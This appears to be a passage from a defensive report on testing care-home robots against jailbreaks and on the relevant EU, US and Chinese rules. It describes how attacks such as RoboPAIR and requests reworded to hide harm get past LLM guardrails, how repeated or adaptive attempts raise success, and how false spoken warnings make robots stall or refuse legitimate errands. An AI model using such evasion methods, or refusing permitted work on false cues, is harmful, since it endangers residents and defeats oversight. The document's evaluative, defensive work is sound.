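| Adaptive attacks | Success when attackers know the safeguards | Testers receive the rules, the skill list and the checker's verdicts |
| Updates | The same tests on each new version | The home repeats them before the update reaches other robots |

In the simulated home, a GPT-4o planner completed 64.8% of safe tasks without a guardrail, 63.8% with AgentSpec and 11.3% with RoboSafe. Because the planner failed about a third of safe tasks even without a guardrail, it presumably also failed some of the harmful tasks in the attacks, which a more capable planner might complete.

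An attacker may want the robot to refuse a task. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes work by Steinberg and Gal in which short, plausible-sounding spoken warnings cause a robot's model to stall its task. The home should test whether a stranger's false warnings can stop the robot from bringing someone a walking frame.

The average delay may not show when a safeguard stops the robot. In the same simulated home, Llama Guard's text-only check of the request stopped attacks after 2% to 6% of the time the unguarded robot needed for the task. A guardrail that checks each action may stop the robot after it has carried out part of the plan. So the supplier should report what the robot had done by the time it stopped.

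Testing with one type of attack isn't enough either. EMBGuard, another trained guardrail, missed 7.7% of harmful requests under one BadRobot attack and 64.7% under RoboPAIR when it checked only their text. Llama Guard, which missed two-thirds of requests reworded to sound harmless, missed only 14.8% under RoboPAIR. A supplier could make either product look good by choosing the right test. The automated attacks in this comparison were aimed at planners rather than guardrails, so an attacker who knew which guardrail the robot used might do better.

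A test result applies to one combination of model, add-on, rules and firmware. If any of them changes, someone should repeat the tests, including the ordinary errands. The home should keep some test requests secret from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the robot to pass a known list.

### Thirty-five trials without a failure

RoboGuard stopped all 35 RoboPAIR attacks on a real robot. To find out how high its true failure rate could still be, let p be the chance that it fails in one trial. If the trials are independent and p is the same in each, the chance of 35 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁵. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

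(1 − p)³⁵ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 0.082

The result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 trials without a failure.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because the 35 attacks consisted of seven harmful behaviours, each worded in five ways. If RoboGuard catches one request to block an exit, it will probably catch the other four wordings too. In the extreme case where all five wordings always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only seven trials, and the upper limit rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 35%.

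The attacks in the trials may also differ from those a care home will face. Ravichandran and colleagues prepared the real-robot attacks against the unguarded planner, so the 8% limit doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to RoboGuard. A supplier that quotes "no failures" should therefore say both how many trials it ran and how many different situations it tested.

### A small chance, repeated

In simulation, RoboPAIR succeeded 2.5% of the time when it could adapt to RoboGuard's decisions. If an attacker makes K independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

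1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.025 and K = 100, that is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. The attacker passes 50% on the 28th attempt.

Real attacks could do better or worse than this. Suppose one wording in 40 always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 2.5%, but someone who repeats a single wording 100 times has only a 2.5% chance of success. But an attacker who learns from each rejection may do better on the next attempt, and one who finds a working request can reuse it on all 200 robots.

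The effort each attempt takes also matters, since 100 attacks at 15 language-model queries each would take 1,500 queries. The home can make repeated attempts harder by requiring a nurse to approve any further requests after three rejections. If each attempt has a 2.5% chance of success, three attempts give an attacker a 7.3% chance overall, although the attacker could return later or use someone else's wristband.

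Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition by sending Llama 2, a chatbot from 2023, the same 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one reply per request, their language-model judge flagged none as harmful. With 100 replies per request, it flagged at least one reply for half of the requests. Some of these flags may be errors, because checking more replies gives a judge more chances to make one. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would flag at least one of 100 harmless replies for about 63% of requests. Even so, one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

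### What a simulator can replace

A real robot would need about 30 hours to run 299 six-minute errands, and those would test only one kind of attack. A simulator can run many copies at once, vary the rooms and let the robot fail without hurting anyone. It's a good place to test plans, permissions and rare combinations of events, such as a false map during a fire alarm.

But Liu and colleagues warn that simulators often idealise vision, physical movement, communication delays and the way a robot stops. For example, a simulated robot may always stop in exactly 50 centimetres, while the real one slides on a wet floor. They propose testing first in standard simulators, then with realistic sensor conditions, and finally on a real robot that responds to its changing surroundings. For dangerous tests on a real robot, they recommend safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets, and an independent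 emergency stop.

For the care home, the last level of testing should include the brakes, bumper switches and handover, with a padded dummy in place of a resident. The testers should also cut the network connection and cover a camera during an errand. Whenever the robot behaves differently from the simulation, someone should correct the simulator before relying on its other results.

### Three benchmarks

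*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) pairs each image with a harmful instruction and a harmless one that the robot could carry out in the same scene. One pair contrasts smashing a water bottle on a counter with putting it in a drawer. The benchmark covers 18 kinds of harm, including crushing, unauthorised recording and deception. The table compares it with the benchmark by Wang and colleagues and with VLA-Risk, which the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes as one of the first unified tests of VLAs under attack.

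| Benchmark | What it measures | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, October 2026 | Harm in a simulated home, false refusals, task success and delay | With a GPT-4o planner, attacks caused harm 47.7% of the time without a guardrail and between 5.8% and 35.6% with one | No real robot |
| RoboJailBench, May 2026 | Whether a model accepts or rejects an instruction about a still image | On the set covering all 18 harms, attacks on Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 succeeded 47.5% of the time, or 35% with RoboGuard | No plan or movement |
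| VLA-Risk | How much VLAs' performance falls under attack | Substantial falls for current models | A failed task isn't necessarily the harm an attacker wanted |

Results in RoboJailBench varied widely around the averages. RoboGuard reduced RoboPAIR's success from 81.1% to 31.1%, but an attack that reworded requests to hide the harm succeeded 94.4% of the time with or without RoboGuard. On driving images, RoboPAIR succeeded 70% of the time without a safety instruction from Google DeepMind researchers and 82% of the time with it. Chance may explain part of that increase, but a supplier shouldn't assume that adding a defence can only help.

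Yeke and colleagues combine security and usefulness in one score:

combined score = 2 × SR × UR / (SR + UR)

SR is the average share of attacks that fail, and UR is the share of harmless instructions that the model accepts. With RoboGuard, SR was 65% and UR was 100%, so their harmonic mean was 2 × 65 × 100 / 165, or 78.8%. This combined score looks respectable even though one attack almost always defeats the system, so a buyer should ask for the separate results.

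It is also odd that adding a safety filter raised acceptance of harmless instructions from 93.3% to 100%. Yeke and colleagues report that RoboGuard sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" or "violently" when it converted instructions into plans. Losing these words might make the combined system more permissive, as well as worse at detecting harm.

None of the three replaces a test of the particular robot. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* also reports an evaluation in which seven VLAs averaged 12.4% success on the easiest of four kinds of manipulation task and 0.5% on the hardest. A low rate of harm from such models would therefore be little evidence that they are safe. The ASIMOV benchmark is useful for comparing models' safety judgement, but it doesn't test a complete robot under attack.

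### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, but the *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* in the Official Journal of the European Union corrected the date. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked to postpone the regulation's cybersecurity provisions to December 2027. But in August 2026, *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, still gave 20 January as the starting date and mentioned no exception for cybersecurity. Suppliers should prepare for January and check the latest consolidated text.

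The main provisions on manipulation are in Annex III, which contains the Regulation's health and safety requirements.

| Subject and section | What the manufacturer must ensure | Care-home example |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against corruption, 1.1.9 | Connected devices don't create hazards, and safety-critical software and data have protection against accidental or deliberate corruption | A Bluetooth connection can't remove the speed limit |
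| Malicious interference, 1.2.1 | Control systems withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, in proportion to the risk | An intruder can't drive the robot into a resident |
| Safety settings, 1.2.1 | Neither the machine nor its operators can change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including during learning | A manager can't turn off collision avoidance |
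| Task and movement space, 1.2.1 | An autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour doesn't act beyond its defined task and space | The robot can't leave the building |
| Records, 1.2.1 | Logs of interventions and safety-software versions cover five years after each upload, and data on safety decisions by self-evolving systems remains available for one year | An authority can find out which software was running during a collision |

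The machine must also identify its installed safety software and collect evidence of changes. *The regulation of machinery products increases focus on cybersecurity*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, notes that this evidence covers both legitimate and illegitimate interventions. A technician's honest mistake should therefore leave a trace too. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from CEMA, a European association of agricultural machinery makers, explains that a software-based safety function must store data each time it makes a decision.

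These provisions leave room for interpretation. "Third parties" covers a visitor or network intruder but poorly describes an owner who wants to misuse the robot, though the rule on safety settings limits what operators can change. The movement space is easy to mark on a floor plan, but the limits of the task depend on the manufacturer's wording. Delivering the wrong pills may fall within "carry objects to residents" but not within "carry objects that staff have approved". The home should ask for the written definition of the task and whether the manufacturer considers a model that doesn't learn after sale "self-evolving".

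The records are meant to show an authority, if it makes a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. This provision doesn't give a resident's family a right to read them, so the home should arrange access in its contract.

The official text on EUR-Lex also requires autonomous mobile machinery to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely and order the machine only to stop, start, or move to a safe position. With these limits, an attacker who steals a supervisor's account shouldn't be able to send the robot on a new errand, but might still be able to stop it.

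#### AI rules that will arrive later

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on EUR-Lex, changes how the EU regulates AI in machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the technical requirements for high-risk AI will move from the EU AI Act into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers may use standards developed under the AI Act until machinery standards are ready.

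According to the UK government memorandum published by the Department for the Economy, AI in a machine is high-risk only if two conditions are met. First, the AI must be a safety component or be able to endanger people if it fails. Second, the machine must fall into a category that requires outside assessment, even if the manufacturer can avoid that assessment by following harmonised standards. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency doesn't qualify, and the UK government expects few current machines to meet both conditions.

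For the care-home robot, a vision model that stops the wheels when someone is near is an obvious candidate. A supplier might argue that the language model only makes the robot more convenient, even though a visitor can persuade it to deliver pills. The home should ask the supplier how it classifies each model and why.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers security beyond physical hazards. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, explains that the Act applies to hardware and software whose expected use involves a direct or indirect data connection, so it covers many machines. Medical devices and cars that fall under certain other EU laws are exempt.

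Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability, or of a severe incident affecting a product's security, must notify the authorities in stages:

1. It sends an early warning within 24 hours.
2. It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours.
3. It sends a final report. For a vulnerability, this is due within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. For an incident, it is due within one month after the 72-hour notification.

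The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. The 24-hour reporting deadline doesn't normally apply to a flaw that a researcher has demonstrated but nobody has used in an attack. The home should therefore ask its supplier to report serious flaws before anyone exploits them.

Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then deal with vulnerabilities without delay and generally provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Each update must remain available for at least ten years after its release or for the rest of this support period, whichever is longer. Where automatic updates are appropriate, they must be on by default, and users must be able to turn them off or postpone them.

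A home that buys a robot now should negotiate to include these update duties in the contract. They generally won't apply to products sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies the product, and half of the robot flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database have no confirmed fix. The reporting duties do cover older products.

Automatic updates also conflict with the advice to test a new model on one robot first. The contract should let the home install urgent security fixes separately from changes to the robot's behaviour.

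### ISO 10218 and rules outside the EU

ISO 10218:2025 is a two-part safety standard. Part 1 covers industrial robots, and Part 2 covers their applications and robot cells. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements where security affects the robot's physical safety. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

Its scope excludes healthcare robots and service robots that the public can reach, so a certificate for an industrial arm wouldn't establish that the care-home robot is safe. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots and is a closer fit. A buyer should ask which edition the assessor used and whether the assessment covered the complete robot, including its language model and network connections.

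US rules depend on the product and the state. If a connected care robot is a medical device, its maker may have to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of software components before it can sell the robot. California has required manufacturers to put reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020. A unique password can be enough to meet that requirement for a device that people can log in to from outside the local network. That rule wouldn't have prevented the Shark flaw, because each vacuum already had its own certificate.

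The US Commerce Department also restricts connected cars that contain certain Chinese or Russian technology. The software restrictions start in model year 2027. These rules may reduce the risk from a hostile supplier, but they don't test whether an approved supplier's car can resist manipulation.

In China, the Cybersecurity Law requires providers of network products, including connected robots, to fix security flaws, inform users and report to the authorities. Rules in force since September 2021 give these providers two days to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The rules also restrict publishing details before a fix is available and giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's provider. They encourage fast reporting, but a European care home with a Chinese-made robot could learn of a flaw after the Chinese government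 does.

### Can engineering prevent misuse?

Vanderelst and Winfield claim that the law, rather than engineering, has to prevent misuse. This is most convincing when a manufacturer wants to build a harmful robot. Outside engineers may show that the robot is harmful, but only someone with legal authority can keep it off the market.

A robot is harder to protect from an owner who can replace its protected hardware. Under the Machinery Regulation, a business that substantially modifies a machine, including its software, takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities. A change counts as substantial only if it creates or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures, so it's unclear whether replacing the language model with a less cautious one would always qualify.

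The claim is too pessimistic about visitors and network intruders. A locked trolley and separate credentials for each robot work even against people who ignore the law or live outside its jurisdiction. Legislation can require these protections, but engineers still have to make them work.

Enforcement also depends on engineering, because an inspector needs a log that the culprit couldn't edit. The home's acceptance test should have a technician change a safety setting on a robot that isn't in service, try to erase the evidence, and then ask an independent assessor to find out what changed.
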